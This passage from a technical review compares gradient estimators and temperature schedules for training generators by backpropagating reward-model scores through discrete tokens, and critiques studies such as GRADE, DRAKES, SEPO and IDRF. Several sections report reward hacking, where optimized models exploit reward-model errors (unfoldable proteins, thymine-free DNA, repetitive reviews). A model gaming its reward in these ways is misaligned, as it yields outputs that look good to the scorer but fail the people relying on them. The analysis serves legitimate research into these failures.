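REBAR starts from the policy gradient, which is unbiased, and uses Gumbel-softmax only to reduce the gradient estimate's noise. Gumbel-softmax supplies a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the noisy estimate and whose average is easier to estimate. Subtracting the control variate cancels much of the noise, and adding back its average keeps the estimate unbiased. With the best scaling, a control variate that has a correlation of 0.9 with the original estimate removes 81% of the variance.

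REBAR's control variate is a policy gradient that uses the reward model's score for a relaxed sample instead of its score for the real token. REBAR subtracts this control variate and adds back its average, which it estimates by differentiating through the reward model. If the reward model scores relaxed samples badly, the control variate correlates less with the real policy gradient and the estimate gets noisier, but the estimate's average is still correct. For f, that average would be +0.25 at any temperature.

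This takes three forward passes and two backward passes per sample. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* suggests that the same computation might be better used on more samples. In its informal count of recent papers, three favored REBAR or RELAX, a related method, and five mostly favored methods that don't use the reward function's gradient.

Several papers from 2026 take other approaches. Hooper and Shekhovtsov define a family of estimators that are exact for linear functions, then find the one with the least variance under a limit on bias. He and Wu go beyond second order with Fini, which is exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree. Fini is meant mainly for numerical variables such as counts, and its extra accuracy can increase the variance. In tests on image models with count variables, the third-order version usually did slightly better than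 the second-order one.

When the choice is between two tokens, no higher-order version of ReinMax is possible. An estimator that multiplies the slope at the sampled token by a weight has only two weights to set, one per token. Requiring it to be exact for x and x² fixes both weights at ReinMax's values, and x³ would need different ones. The function f is cubic, so ReinMax is not exact for it.

In *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective*, Sornwanee (2026) gets an unbiased gradient for yes-or-no choices from a single evaluation of the reward. The reward of a sampled choice jumps when the choice flips, and ordinary differentiation misses the jump. Sornwanee multiplies the reward by a factor that falls to zero where the flip occurs, which removes the jump. Like the policy gradient, this method does not use the reward model's slopes, so it gives up the information that makes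 backpropagation attractive.

*Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) reduces the bias of the straight-through gradient by combining it with unbiased estimates that use only loss values but require more computation. The discrete operation in this work is rounding a network's weights to low precision, not choosing tokens.

### Which methods have reached language models

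The plain straight-through estimator is the one that has been applied to large language models. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* uses it for the sampled-token results on Dream 7B. The more elaborate estimators have mostly been tested on smaller problems. Liu and colleagues tested ReinMax on VAEs, a parsing task and automated network architecture design. Paulus and colleagues tested Gumbel-Rao on VAEs and parsing, and He and Wu ran experiments on images, topic models and simulated recordings of neurons. Gourevitch and colleagues come closer with ReDGE, which builds a relaxed sample by gradually removing noise and includes the plain estimator and ReinMax as special cases. They used it to guide discrete diffusion models toward higher rewards without training the models' weights.

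A reward model that follows the dominant token in a mixture would lead to a gradient that has the right sign, unlike with f, but is far too small. The steep step used earlier to represent such a model, σ((x − 0.5)/0.05), has a slope of about 0.0009 at either end. With equal probabilities, the plain estimator and ReinMax would then both give a gradient of about 0.0002 instead of 0.25, and even a weak KL penalty could outweigh it.

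## Choosing a temperature and a schedule

The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the scores it divides. In σ(d/τ), doubling every margin d has the same effect as halving τ, so a value copied from another paper can be far too high or too low. Developers can measure the spread of the margins and set τ in proportion to it. They can then decide whether to lower τ during training, and use the score of discrete outputs to decide when to stop.

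### Matching the temperature to the scores

The slope of σ(d/τ) peaks at 1/(4τ), where d = 0, so dividing τ by ten makes the largest slope ten times steeper. It also makes the band of pairs with a useful gradient, which is about 10τ wide, ten times narrower. Suppose the margins are spread evenly between −10 and 10:

| τ | Largest slope | Average slope | Pairs inside the band | Batches of 64 with no pair in the band |
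|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.050 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.050 | 0.5% | 73% |

An average slope of 0.05 is correct here, because it is the rate at which pairs would cross zero if all the margins rose together. Lowering τ below 1 doesn't change this average but concentrates it in fewer pairs. At τ = 0.01, most batches have almost no gradient and a few have a very large one.

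Operations in series make this worse because their slopes multiply. If five smoothed comparisons at τ = 0.1 feed into one another, the gradient through the chain grows about 98-fold when every input is at its threshold and shrinks to about a millionth when every input is 0.5 away.

At τ = 10 the curve is almost a straight line over the whole range. The slope is nearly the same for every pair, so training raises the average margin but treats a pair that is about to flip almost the same as one whose margin is far from zero.

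Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, advise matching the width of the smoothing to the expected variation in its input. For the margins in the table, that suggests starting near τ = 2, where the band covers the full range. Yang and colleagues measured reference-model margins with a standard deviation of 47 nats. If such margins are centered on zero and roughly normal, τ = 1 would cover about 8% of pairs and τ = 10 about 71%. The spread also changes during training, so it helps to track the ratio of the spread to τ.

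With Gumbel-softmax, the choice of temperature also depends on the number of plausible tokens. The sum of a mixture's squared weights is 1 for a single token and close to 0 for an even blend of many. With two equally likely tokens, this sum averages 0.67 at τ = 1. As the number of equally likely tokens grows, the average approaches 1 − τ for temperatures up to 1, which is 0.9 at τ = 0.1 but zero at τ = 1. A temperature that works for a choice among a few options can therefore produce a mixture with no dominant token when a language model spreads its probability over many.

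### Mixtures that no single choice can match

Differentiable logic-gate networks provide the best controlled evidence on this problem. They are image classifiers built from Boolean operations such as AND and OR. Each neuron has two inputs and ends up as one of 16 operations, or gates. In the standard method, the neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates' results during training, and afterwards developers keep only the gate with the largest weight.

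The gate with the largest weight may not be the one that the mixture most resembles. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives the example of a neuron with weight 0.4 on "output A", 0.3 on "output B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the mixture outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to "A or B". But the developer would keep "output A" because it has the largest weight, and that gate outputs 0 for (0,1).

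In *Mind the Gap: Removing the Discretization Gap in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested these networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell by about 3% when they replaced the mixtures of gates with single gates. This drop is a relaxation gap, the difference between a score on relaxed outputs and the same score on discrete outputs. Deeper networks had larger gaps that took longer to close. In the standard 12-layer network, about half of the neurons had barely moved from their initial mixtures.

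Adding Gumbel noise and using one sampled gate in the forward pass, with a straight-through gradient, reduced the gap by 98%. Training also reached the same accuracy 4.5 times faster. With this method, Yousefi and colleagues then varied τ:

| τ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best test accuracy | 54.7% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 49.0% |
| Thousands of iterations to come within 1% of it | 972 | 632 | 440 | 918 | 1,342 |

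Accuracy hardly changed over a tenfold range of temperatures, but training time more than doubled between the fastest and slowest settings in that range. Since the forward pass used a single gate throughout, τ affected only the gradient. The table therefore doesn't show how high τ can go when the forward pass uses mixtures.

Yousefi and colleagues credit the noise with smoothing the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to rounding. Their derivation is an expansion in powers of 1/τ, which is accurate only at high temperatures, yet they use it to explain what happens at τ = 0.1. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, tested the explanation by varying the noise and the forward pass separately. These are the largest gaps during training at τ = 2, on black-and-white images of handwritten digits:

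| Forward pass | Without noise | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of gates | 24% | 40% |
| Single gate | 0% | 1% |

The noise widened the gap for mixtures, so most of the reduction came from using a single gate in the forward pass. Yousefi and colleagues found that noise alone reduced the gap somewhat in their deeper networks, but they too got a smaller gap with a single gate. Most of the gap had closed by the end of Kim's runs, when it was 0.6% without noise and 2.1% with it. A developer who stopped training midway would have had a network whose discrete accuracy was much lower than its relaxed accuracy.

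Low temperatures caused a different failure. With sampled gates and a straight-through gradient, accuracy on the digits fell from about 98% to 51% at τ = 0.05. Kim attributes this to the gradient concentrating on whichever gate the noise picked, which reinforces poor early choices. On CIFAR-10, Kim's worst accuracy was 19%, whereas Yousefi and colleagues reached 57% at τ = 0.05 with the same kind of estimator. They needed about 600,000 iterations to get close to 57%, and Kim trained for 60,000, so slow learning may explain part of the collapse.

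### Bias and noise over many steps

Agent-based models simulate many individuals, such as people in an epidemic, who make discrete choices at each time step. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues illustrate the choice of τ with a random walk that moves up by 1 with probability p = 0.4 and down by 1 otherwise. After t steps, the gradient of the average position with respect to p is exactly 2t. They estimated this gradient with Gumbel-softmax for up to 50 steps. At τ = 1, the estimates clustered, but their average drifted further from the true value at each step. At τ = 0.1, the average was close to the true value, but individual estimates varied widely. τ = 0.5 gave a reasonable balance between bias and variance.

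The estimator's formula gives approximate values for step 50, where the true gradient is 100. The last two columns show the typical (root-mean-square) error:

| τ | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Error of one run | Error of a 64-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 10 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 34 | 34 | 4 |

The best temperature depends on the batch size. With one run, τ = 0.5 has the smallest error. Averaging 64 runs removes most of the noise at τ = 0.1 but doesn't reduce the bias at τ = 1, so developers who can run large batches can use lower temperatures.

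The walk is an unusually simple case. Its steps are independent and add up, so the estimate at τ = 1 is 32% too low at every length. Long token sequences may not follow this pattern, because each token affects the ones after it. If a token's effect on the reward had to pass through five relaxed choices in series, and each kept 68% of the gradient, 15% would remain. Replacing a token with a mixture of tokens can also change what comes next. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) warns that averaging over the possible events at each step changes a simulation's dynamics. But a pretrained language model gives many tokens a probability near 1, and relaxing those choices changes little.

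The closest evidence on tokens comes from small networks trained from scratch. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, had one network describe an image to another in up to 14 tokens, from a vocabulary of 10,000. When they trained on soft tokens and tested on discrete ones, the success rate dropped by up to 20%. They switched to a straight-through estimator, for which the best fixed temperature was 1.2.

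A straight-through method can use separate temperatures for sampling and for the gradient. Shah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, found that the best pairs were far apart:

| Task | Sampling temperature | Gradient temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with binary neurons | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Image autoencoder | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Logic-gate network | 0.1 | 2.0 |

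When the sampling and gradient temperatures were set separately, 11% of neurons in the binary classifier received almost no gradient at the end of training, compared with 47% when the two temperatures had to be equal and 60% with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. To avoid testing every combination, Shah and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature first and then the gradient temperature. In a language model, changing the sampling temperature also changes which responses the reward model scores, so training improves the policy at that temperature but perhaps not at the temperature used to generate responses for users.

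### Lowering the temperature during training

Annealing starts with a high τ, so that most choices receive a gradient, and lowers it as training proceeds. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026), which trains networks to keep only some of their weights, uses an exponential schedule:

τ at step t = max( τ_end, τ_start · (τ_end/τ_start)^(t/T) ).

Here T is the number of steps over which the temperature falls. A schedule from 2 to 0.5 over 10,000 steps would reach 1 after 5,000.

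Cooling too quickly can ruin training. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) trained a network to work out a hidden operation on a list from examples. The network had two Gumbel-softmax temperatures, which fell from 8 and 2 to 0.5 and then stayed there. All runs lasted 100,000 steps:

| Steps spent cooling | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
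| Accuracy | 0% | 41% | 100% |

The fastest schedule left 99,000 steps at τ = 0.5, but the network never recovered. Every run ended at the same temperature, so the final temperature can't explain the failure, and the early phase must have mattered.

Slow cooling can also cause problems, because a policy may settle on a solution that scores well only on the smooth objective. In the earlier ten-pair example, Policy A misorders four pairs by 1 each and Policy B misorders two, yet A scores better on the smooth count at τ = 1. Suppose training reaches A and then lowers τ to 0.1. B now scores better, but the slope on each of A's four errors has fallen from 0.20 to 0.0005, which leaves almost no gradient to correct them. The ranking flips at τ = 0.39, where the slope is still 0.17, so a schedule that spends many steps just below that temperature has a better chance of correcting the errors. In real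 training nobody knows where that point is, which is a reason to compare several schedules by their discrete scores.

Annealing has sometimes helped only slightly. *Differentiable Systematic Resampling for Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which tracks a chaotic system from noisy observations, compared a fixed temperature of 0.1 with annealing from 1 to 0.1. Annealing lowered the tracking error from −29.9 to −30.3 decibels over ten runs, and the results varied less between runs. The other four measures also improved, but those gains could be due to chance. The comparison did not include a fixed temperature above 0.1, which might have done as well.

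### Learned and adaptive temperatures

Some methods learn the temperature during training. Havrylov and Titov had a small network predict 1/τ for each token, which raised the success rate by only 0.8% on average over a tuned fixed value. Learning τ is risky when the forward pass is fully soft, because training moves τ toward the value that gives the best surrogate score. For Policy A, the smooth count is highest near τ = 1, so a learned temperature would stay there and the error would remain.

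Kim's method, CAGE, sets the gradient temperature from the network's confidence, measured as the average size of the largest weight in each neuron. The temperature starts near 3 and falls toward 0.5 as confidence rises. On CIFAR-10, CAGE reached about 58% accuracy, roughly the same as the best fixed temperature, so its main benefit is avoiding a search for that temperature.

Another option is to adjust the temperature according to the reward. In *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025) trained drone controllers whose neurons either fire or stay silent. Steep surrogate slopes, which correspond to low temperatures, gave deep layers little gradient. Shallow slopes gave them more, but its direction was nearly random relative to the gradient from the steepest slope. The choice of slope hardly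 mattered when the controllers imitated recorded flights. In reinforcement learning, shallow or scheduled slopes improved performance by a factor of 2.1, which Van den Berghe and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients encouraging exploration. Their adaptive schedule steepens the slope as the reward rises. For a language model, that reward should be computed on discrete text, since a rising score on mixtures could lower the temperature when the model is near the wrong solution.

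### When to stop

High confidence does not guarantee, in general, that a network will change little when each choice becomes discrete, as Gerlach (2026) proves in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. Confidence alone is therefore not a reliable sign that training can stop. Suppose 1,000 neurons each choose between 0 and 1, the network outputs their sum divided by 10, and the correct output is 1. If every neuron puts 99% of its weight on 0, the relaxed sum is 10 and the output is exactly right. Keeping each neuron's most likely choice makes both the sum and the output 0, although any network with ten 1s would have been correct. Sampling each choice would give ten 1s on average, so the error also depends on how developers turn probabilities into choices.

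In Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10, a neuron's uncertainty only weakly predicted how much the loss changed when the neuron was fixed to one gate. Switching to discrete gates before the end of training worked better than waiting. In one small network, fixing all the gates after 400,000 of 600,000 steps gave 66.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for rounding at the end. Fixing gates one at a time, according to their predicted effect on the loss, was more elaborate but did no better, at 66.3%.

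For a language model, the equivalent is to use real tokens in the forward pass during the last part of training, and to stop when the reward of text generated with the deployment settings no longer improves.

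## Experiments that backpropagate rewards through generated tokens

Several studies have trained generators by backpropagating gradients from a reward model through the generated tokens. They cover film reviews, DNA, proteins and images. The gradient passes through anywhere from one relaxed choice per token, in a one-step image generator, to 64 in a row, in a language model writing a paragraph. These studies mostly score finished, discrete outputs, so a relaxation that badly misdirected training should result in a poor score. Few of them include an otherwise identical policy-gradient run.

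### GRADE and film reviews

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B (the policy) to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The policy received the first sentence or two of a review and generated up to 64 tokens. The reward model was a frozen network with the same architecture and a small classifier on top. Nel trained the classifier on 5,000 labeled reviews, and its accuracy on held-out reviews was above 90%. The two networks share a vocabulary, so the reward model can take the policy's mixtures of tokens as input.

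One version of the method feeds Gumbel-softmax mixtures both to the reward model and back to the policy as its next input. The other is a straight-through version. Nel compared both with PPO and with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with a running-average baseline. Every run had 250 updates of 16 responses each.

| Method | Test reward | Best validation reward | Reported gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
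| Straight-through | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.050 |
| Soft tokens | 0.590 | 0.587 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | 0.573 | not given |

The test set has 25,000 prompts, so the standard error of each test reward is only about 0.002. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because Nel reports no repeated runs. The paper's significance tests compare rewards from the last 50 steps of each run. The differences are significant for every pair of runs except PPO and REINFORCE, but another random seed might have ordered the methods differently.

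The policy-gradient baselines may also have been weak. All four methods used the same learning rate, and Nel doesn't describe tuning it for any of them. The paper gives no score for the untrained model, but it was probably not far below REINFORCE's 0.617, since REINFORCE's KL divergence from the reference model stayed near zero. If the reward is a probability and the divergence was 0.01 nats, for example, the two scores could differ by at most 0.07. In that case REINFORCE had barely begun to learn after 250 updates, and PPO may have made the model worse. The straight-through run also took about two hours, against one hour for REINFORCE, so REINFORCE could have had twice as many updates in the same time.

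### How far the winning policy moved

The straight-through policy had the highest KL divergence of the four, at about 10 to 12 nats. Nel takes this as a sign that stable gradients allow larger updates. But the objective subtracts 0.1 per nat, so the penalty is between 1.0 and 1.2, which is more than the reward if the reward is a probability. Reward minus penalty would then be about −0.3 for the straight-through policy and about 0.6 for REINFORCE. The ranking would be reversed on the objective that all four methods were supposed to maximize.

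A biased reward gradient could produce this result by upsetting the balance between reward and penalty. But the KL figures may be wrong. PPO's divergence fell during training, which is odd because the policy starts as a copy of its reference model, so the divergence should start at zero.

The same classifier trained and judged the policy, and nothing measured fluency. A sentiment score can miss severe repetition, as Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *IDRF*. They used policy gradients to make a small diffusion language model write one-star fashion reviews, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The classifier's average log-probability of one star rose from −5.07 to −0.008, close to the maximum of 0. But 906 of 1,000 reviews ran to the 127-token limit without ending, repeating words such as "junk" and "garbage". This text was also more predictable to GPT-2 than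 the original model's, so a standard fluency check would have missed the problem. That run involved no relaxation, so a high sentiment score is weak evidence of writing quality whichever gradient estimator is used.

### The temperature and the soft version's poor result

Nel scheduled the temperature τ to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when τ was still about 1.82. Nel plots reward against τ and finds that rewards improved as τ fell. Both changed over the course of training, so the plot doesn't show which temperature is better.

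At such a high temperature, the mixtures are hardly recognizable as text. To save memory, the method mixes only the 256 most probable tokens. If one of them has probability 0.9 and the other 255 share the rest equally, then at τ = 1.8, ignoring the noise, the top token gets a weight of only 0.22. At τ = 0.5 it would get almost all the weight. The soft version therefore scored 0.590 with very blurred tokens, and it might have scored differently if the schedule had been completed.

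The soft version's training curve contains a relaxation gap. Its reward stayed around 0.35 during training, when it was computed on mixtures, but reached 0.587 in validation. Nel attributes the higher validation reward to good generalization and suggests that soft tokens act as a regularizer, but also notes that models are trained on soft tokens and tested with hard sampling. The simpler explanation is that the classifier gave mixtures lower scores than real text. A developer who watched only the training curve would have thought the policy much worse than it was.

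The straight-through version has no such gap, because its training rewards come from real tokens. Its test reward was still 0.077 higher than its best validation reward. Validation ran every 100 steps, so if training stopped at step 250, the last check was at step 200. The reward was still rising, so the 50 updates after that check could account for some of the difference.

### Low variance as an explanation

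Nel credits the straight-through version's success to low gradient variance, "over 14× lower" than REINFORCE's. Nel labels the underlying figures as variances in the table but as standard deviations in the text, so the reduction in variance is either about 14-fold or about 200-fold. Neither number adjusts for the size of the gradient. Multiplying a gradient estimate by 0.1 reduces its standard deviation tenfold without making its direction any more reliable, and Nel's optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels such changes of scale.

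A gradient estimator with low variance can also have a large bias. In the earlier two-token example, the plain straight-through estimator had no variance and pointed the wrong way every time. Nel's result does show that the gradient was useful for this classifier, since the reward on real text rose. But nobody compared that gradient with the true one, so how far apart they were is unknown.

A proposition in the paper states that, under "mild regularity conditions", the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has more variance than the policy gradient. The soft version's figure of 68.44, against 0.050 for REINFORCE, contradicts this. The proof is only a sketch that appeals to experience with other models. The proposition also conflicts with the next one, which states that variance increases as τ falls. The variance of Gumbel-softmax grows without limit as τ approaches zero, while the policy gradient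 doesn't depend on τ, so Gumbel-softmax must have the higher variance when τ is low enough.

Gradient norms occasionally exceeded 200 in this experiment, but low temperature can't explain the explosion because τ never went below 1.8. The more likely cause is the length of the chain, since each mixture becomes an input for the next step and the gradient passes through the policy up to 64 times. The straight-through version has a chain of the same length but remained stable, perhaps because real tokens keep the network on familiar inputs.

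### DRAKES on DNA and proteins

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRAKES, which applies the same idea to diffusion models that fill in a masked sequence over many steps. DRAKES replaces every sampling step with Gumbel-softmax, so the gradient can run from the reward back through the generation process. It also penalizes the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' whole trajectories.

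Their first task was to design DNA sequences, 200 bases long, that strongly activate genes in a line of liver cells called HepG2. The second was to write protein sequences that fold into a given three-dimensional shape and are stable. The reward models predict gene activity and stability. Wang and colleagues ran both tasks with and without the KL penalty:

| Measure | Original model | DRAKES | DRAKES without KL |
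|---|---|---|---|
| DNA: predicted activity | 0.17 | 5.61 | 6.44 |
| DNA: predicted accessible in HepG2 | 1.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| DNA: similarity to natural sequences | −0.06 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Protein: predicted stable | 36.6% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Protein: predicted to fold correctly | 90.9% | 91.8% | 34.1% |
| Protein: both | 34.4% | 78.6% | 34.1% |

Accessibility means that the cell's machinery can reach the DNA, which is necessary for a sequence to be active. Similarity is the correlation between the frequencies of three-base patterns in the designs and in the most active natural sequences. Without the KL penalty, every protein was stable according to the judge, but only a third would fold into the right shape, and training did not improve the combined measure.

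The scores in the table come from separate models from those that supplied the reward, but these can still make the same mistakes. For DNA, Wang and colleagues trained the activity judge on different chromosomes from the reward model, but acknowledge that chromosomes contain many similar regions, so both models overrated the same sequences. The accessibility classifier, which they trained on a different kind of measurement, exposed the problem. For proteins, the judge's training data included the test proteins and the reward model's did not, and the advantage of dropping the KL penalty nearly vanished in the judge's scores.

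The protein results also help distinguish relaxation error from reward-model error. Wang and colleagues scored the finished sequences with the reward model that had guided the training. The median score was 0.16 for the original model, 0.70 for DRAKES and 0.83 for DRAKES without KL, so the relaxed gradient had raised the reward on real sequences. The error was in the reward model, which gave high scores to proteins that don't fold, and a more accurate gradient would not have corrected it.

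### Choices inside DRAKES

At the last generation step, DRAKES uses a straight-through estimator, so the reward model receives a real sequence. Earlier steps still pass mixtures to the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues observed "a boost" from using the estimator, which they attribute to giving the reward model the kind of input it was trained on. They don't report how large the boost was. Results from a run with mixtures at the last step would have shown how much the reward model's errors on mixtures matter, with everything else the same.

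The temperature falls within each generation, so early steps are smoother than late ones. This made little difference in Wang and colleagues' ablation, although they write that it helps training. For proteins, the success rate was 80.3% with a constant temperature and 78.6% with a falling one. For DNA, predicted activity was 5.89 and 5.61 respectively, and accessibility was about the same.

The length of the backward pass mattered much more. Although the DNA model generates in 128 steps, Wang and colleagues stopped the gradient after a set number:

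| Steps included in the gradient | Predicted activity | Accessible | Similarity to natural sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.17 | 95.9% | 0.57 |
| 50 | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| 75 | 4.61 | 52.8% | 0.24 |

Cutting off the gradient biases training, because it no longer accounts for how early choices affect the reward. Yet including 75 steps in the gradient gave by far the worst result. Wang and colleagues attribute this to gradients accumulating over a long trajectory, which makes optimization harder. GRADE's soft version had a similar problem with 64 tokens. The main form of DRAKES therefore optimizes most of the trajectory only indirectly, through parameters that all the steps share.

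Wang and colleagues also ran a small test on language, training a 130-million-parameter diffusion model to write 20-token passages that a classifier would rate as nontoxic. The average score rose from 7.00 to 10.04, compared with 9.82 for the best method that steers generation without training. The score appears to come from the classifier that supplied the reward, and they don't report fluency or likelihood for these passages. They describe a run without the KL penalty but give no result for it.

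### Policy gradients on the same DNA task

SEPO trains the same pretrained DNA model with policy gradients. Its published results beat DRAKES's on both main measures, with predicted accessibility of 99.5%, or 99.9% for a variant that adds correction steps during sampling. Gromadskii and colleagues evaluated the released models and got 8.7% and 47.4%.

Gromadskii and colleagues traced the discrepancy to an evaluation file. The accessibility classifier has separate outputs for several cell lines, and SEPO's public notebook reads the one for GM12878 instead of HepG2. They note that this doesn't establish how every published number was produced. They did reproduce DRAKES's results closely, with 92.3% accessible against the published 92.5%.

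Their own method, IDRF, also uses policy gradients but keeps the policy close to the original model in a different way. It trains an auxiliary network to predict masked parts of the policy's outputs, then penalizes the policy when this network predicts them much better than the original model does. If the auxiliary network were perfect, the penalty would be at least as large as the KL divergence between the two models' finished sequences. In practice, the network is imperfect, and the method applies the penalty to partly finished sequences.

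| Method | Predicted activity | Accessible | Similarity to natural sequences | Generation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.3% | 0.89 | 128 |
| SEPO | 7.60 | 8.7% | 0.46 | 128 |
| SEPO with correction steps | 7.66 | 47.4% | 0.64 | 128 |
| IDRF | 7.22 | 95.3% | 0.68 | 8 |

DRAKES, which uses relaxed gradients, does better than SEPO on every metric except the one both optimize. But IDRF, which never differentiates the reward, had higher activity than DRAKES and slightly better accessibility, though its sequences were less similar to natural ones. SEPO and IDRF are both policy-gradient methods, yet their results differ from each other as much as either's differ from those of DRAKES. These differences seem more likely to come from how each method stays near the original model than from the gradient estimator.

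### Rewards for images

Soft-Di[M]O uses expected embeddings to train image generators that produce all their tokens in one step. Zhu and colleagues first distill a slower diffusion model into the one-step generator, then tune the generator on differentiable rewards. After this tuning, the text-to-image generator scored higher than the diffusion model on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, and on HPS, a model of human preferences. Adjusting the generator's input embeddings for each image raised reward scores further.

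This is an easy case for a relaxation because the gradient crosses only one relaxed choice per token and the generator is usually confident about each token. A decoder also turns the mixtures into a picture, so the image reward model never receives a mixture of tokens. A language reward model has no such decoder in front of it. Beating the teacher shows that the gradients were useful, but not that they were better than policy gradients, because the teacher had no reward tuning.

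Gromadskii and colleagues provide a comparison of sorts. They included ReDGE, the method that steers a diffusion model with relaxed gradients while it generates, in a test on ten kinds of image. The reward was a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Three other models served as judges, and the table includes two of them:

| Method | CLIP score (optimized) | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
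|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 128 steps | 23.1 | −0.73 | 25.1 |
| ReDGE | 37.8 | 0.30 | 26.0 |
| Policy gradient, no penalty | 26.1 | −0.49 | 22.6 |
| IDRF | 27.7 | 0.88 | 27.7 |

ReDGE raised the optimized CLIP score much more than either policy-gradient method, so its relaxed gradients were clearly effective on the finished images, but the judges rated IDRF higher. However, ReDGE makes 400 gradient updates per image and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while the policy-gradient methods train a four-step generator in advance, so the difference could come from how strongly each method optimizes the CLIP score.

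### Reinforcement learning on soft reasoning tokens

Other experiments train language models to reason in soft tokens, which are mixtures of tokens, before answering, but don't backpropagate a reward through them. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds noise to each mixture's embedding. Because the noise has a known distribution, researchers can compute how likely the policy was to produce a given noisy embedding, and a policy gradient can raise or lower that likelihood depending on whether the final answer was correct. The reward is never differentiated, so the gradient avoids the bias of Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators.

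These experiments therefore test a different problem, the mismatch between training on mixtures and using real tokens afterwards. With Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, soft training matched ordinary training when each model had one attempt per problem. When a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct, soft training did better, which suggests that it produces more varied reasoning. Training with soft tokens and then generating ordinary ones worked best.

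This result is more encouraging than Havrylov and Titov's, whose networks lost up to 20% of their success rate when they switched from soft tokens to discrete ones. Those networks had learned to communicate from scratch, while a pretrained language model has already learned to use real tokens. The noise may help as well, by preventing the policy from relying on one exact mixture.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel noise and keeps soft tokens at both stages. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it beat GRPO with ordinary tokens by an average of 2.19 percentage points with 32 attempts, but by a negligible 0.13 points with one. In both studies, soft tokens seem to improve the variety of answers more than the accuracy of a single answer.

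### Relaxed and unbiased gradients compared

The most closely matched comparison of the two kinds of gradient is between two runs that were reported only as ablations. One is DRAKES without its KL penalty, and the other is a policy gradient with no penalty, which Gromadskii and colleagues ran with the same 128 generation steps. Both runs started from the same pretrained DNA model and used the same reward model. Both also scored about 128,000 sequences, assuming each of DRAKES's 1,000 training steps used a full batch.

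| Without any penalty | Predicted activity | Accessible | Similarity to natural sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed gradient (DRAKES) | 6.41 | 82.8% | 0.31 |
| Policy gradient | 7.43 | 0.1% | 0.24 |

The policy gradient raised predicted activity further, which is surprising if the main advantage of differentiating a reward is that it extracts more information from each sample. It also ruined the sequences, as 99.7% of the 1,920 designs contained no thymine, one of the four bases of DNA. This kind of reward hacking evidently can occur without a relaxation.

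This comparison does not show that relaxed gradients are safer. DRAKES ended with lower predicted activity, so it may have kept more accessible sequences only because it had optimized the reward less. With a longer run or a higher learning rate, it might have reached the same point as the policy gradient. DRAKES also cut off its gradient after 50 steps, and the policy gradient result comes from a single training run. Separating the effect of the estimator from the strength of optimization would require comparing the two methods at equal activity or at an equal distance from the original model.

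GRADE is the only one of these studies that trains a language model of several billion parameters with both relaxed gradients and policy gradients on the same reward, but its runs ended at very different distances from the reference model, so they don't show which gradient optimizes the reward better. A better test would tune the learning rate separately for each estimator, repeat every run with several seeds, and compare the policies at equal KL divergence on real text. It would score them with both the training reward model and a separate judge, to check whether higher reward also meant better text.

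## Finding out whether a relaxation has misled training

When reward rises during training, the model's text may have improved, or the reward model may be scoring that text too high. If the run uses soft tokens, the reward model may also be scoring the token mixtures too high. Three scores for the same checkpoint distinguish these explanations.

### Splitting the error in two

The relaxed score is the reward model's score for mixtures of tokens. The discrete score is the same reward model's score for real text from the same policy. The third score comes from an independent judge that reads the real text. Then

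relaxed − judge = (relaxed − discrete) + (discrete − judge).

The first bracket is the relaxation gap, and the second is the reward model's error. If the scores were 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, the relaxation gap would be 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and the reward model's error would be 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, for a total error of 0.35.

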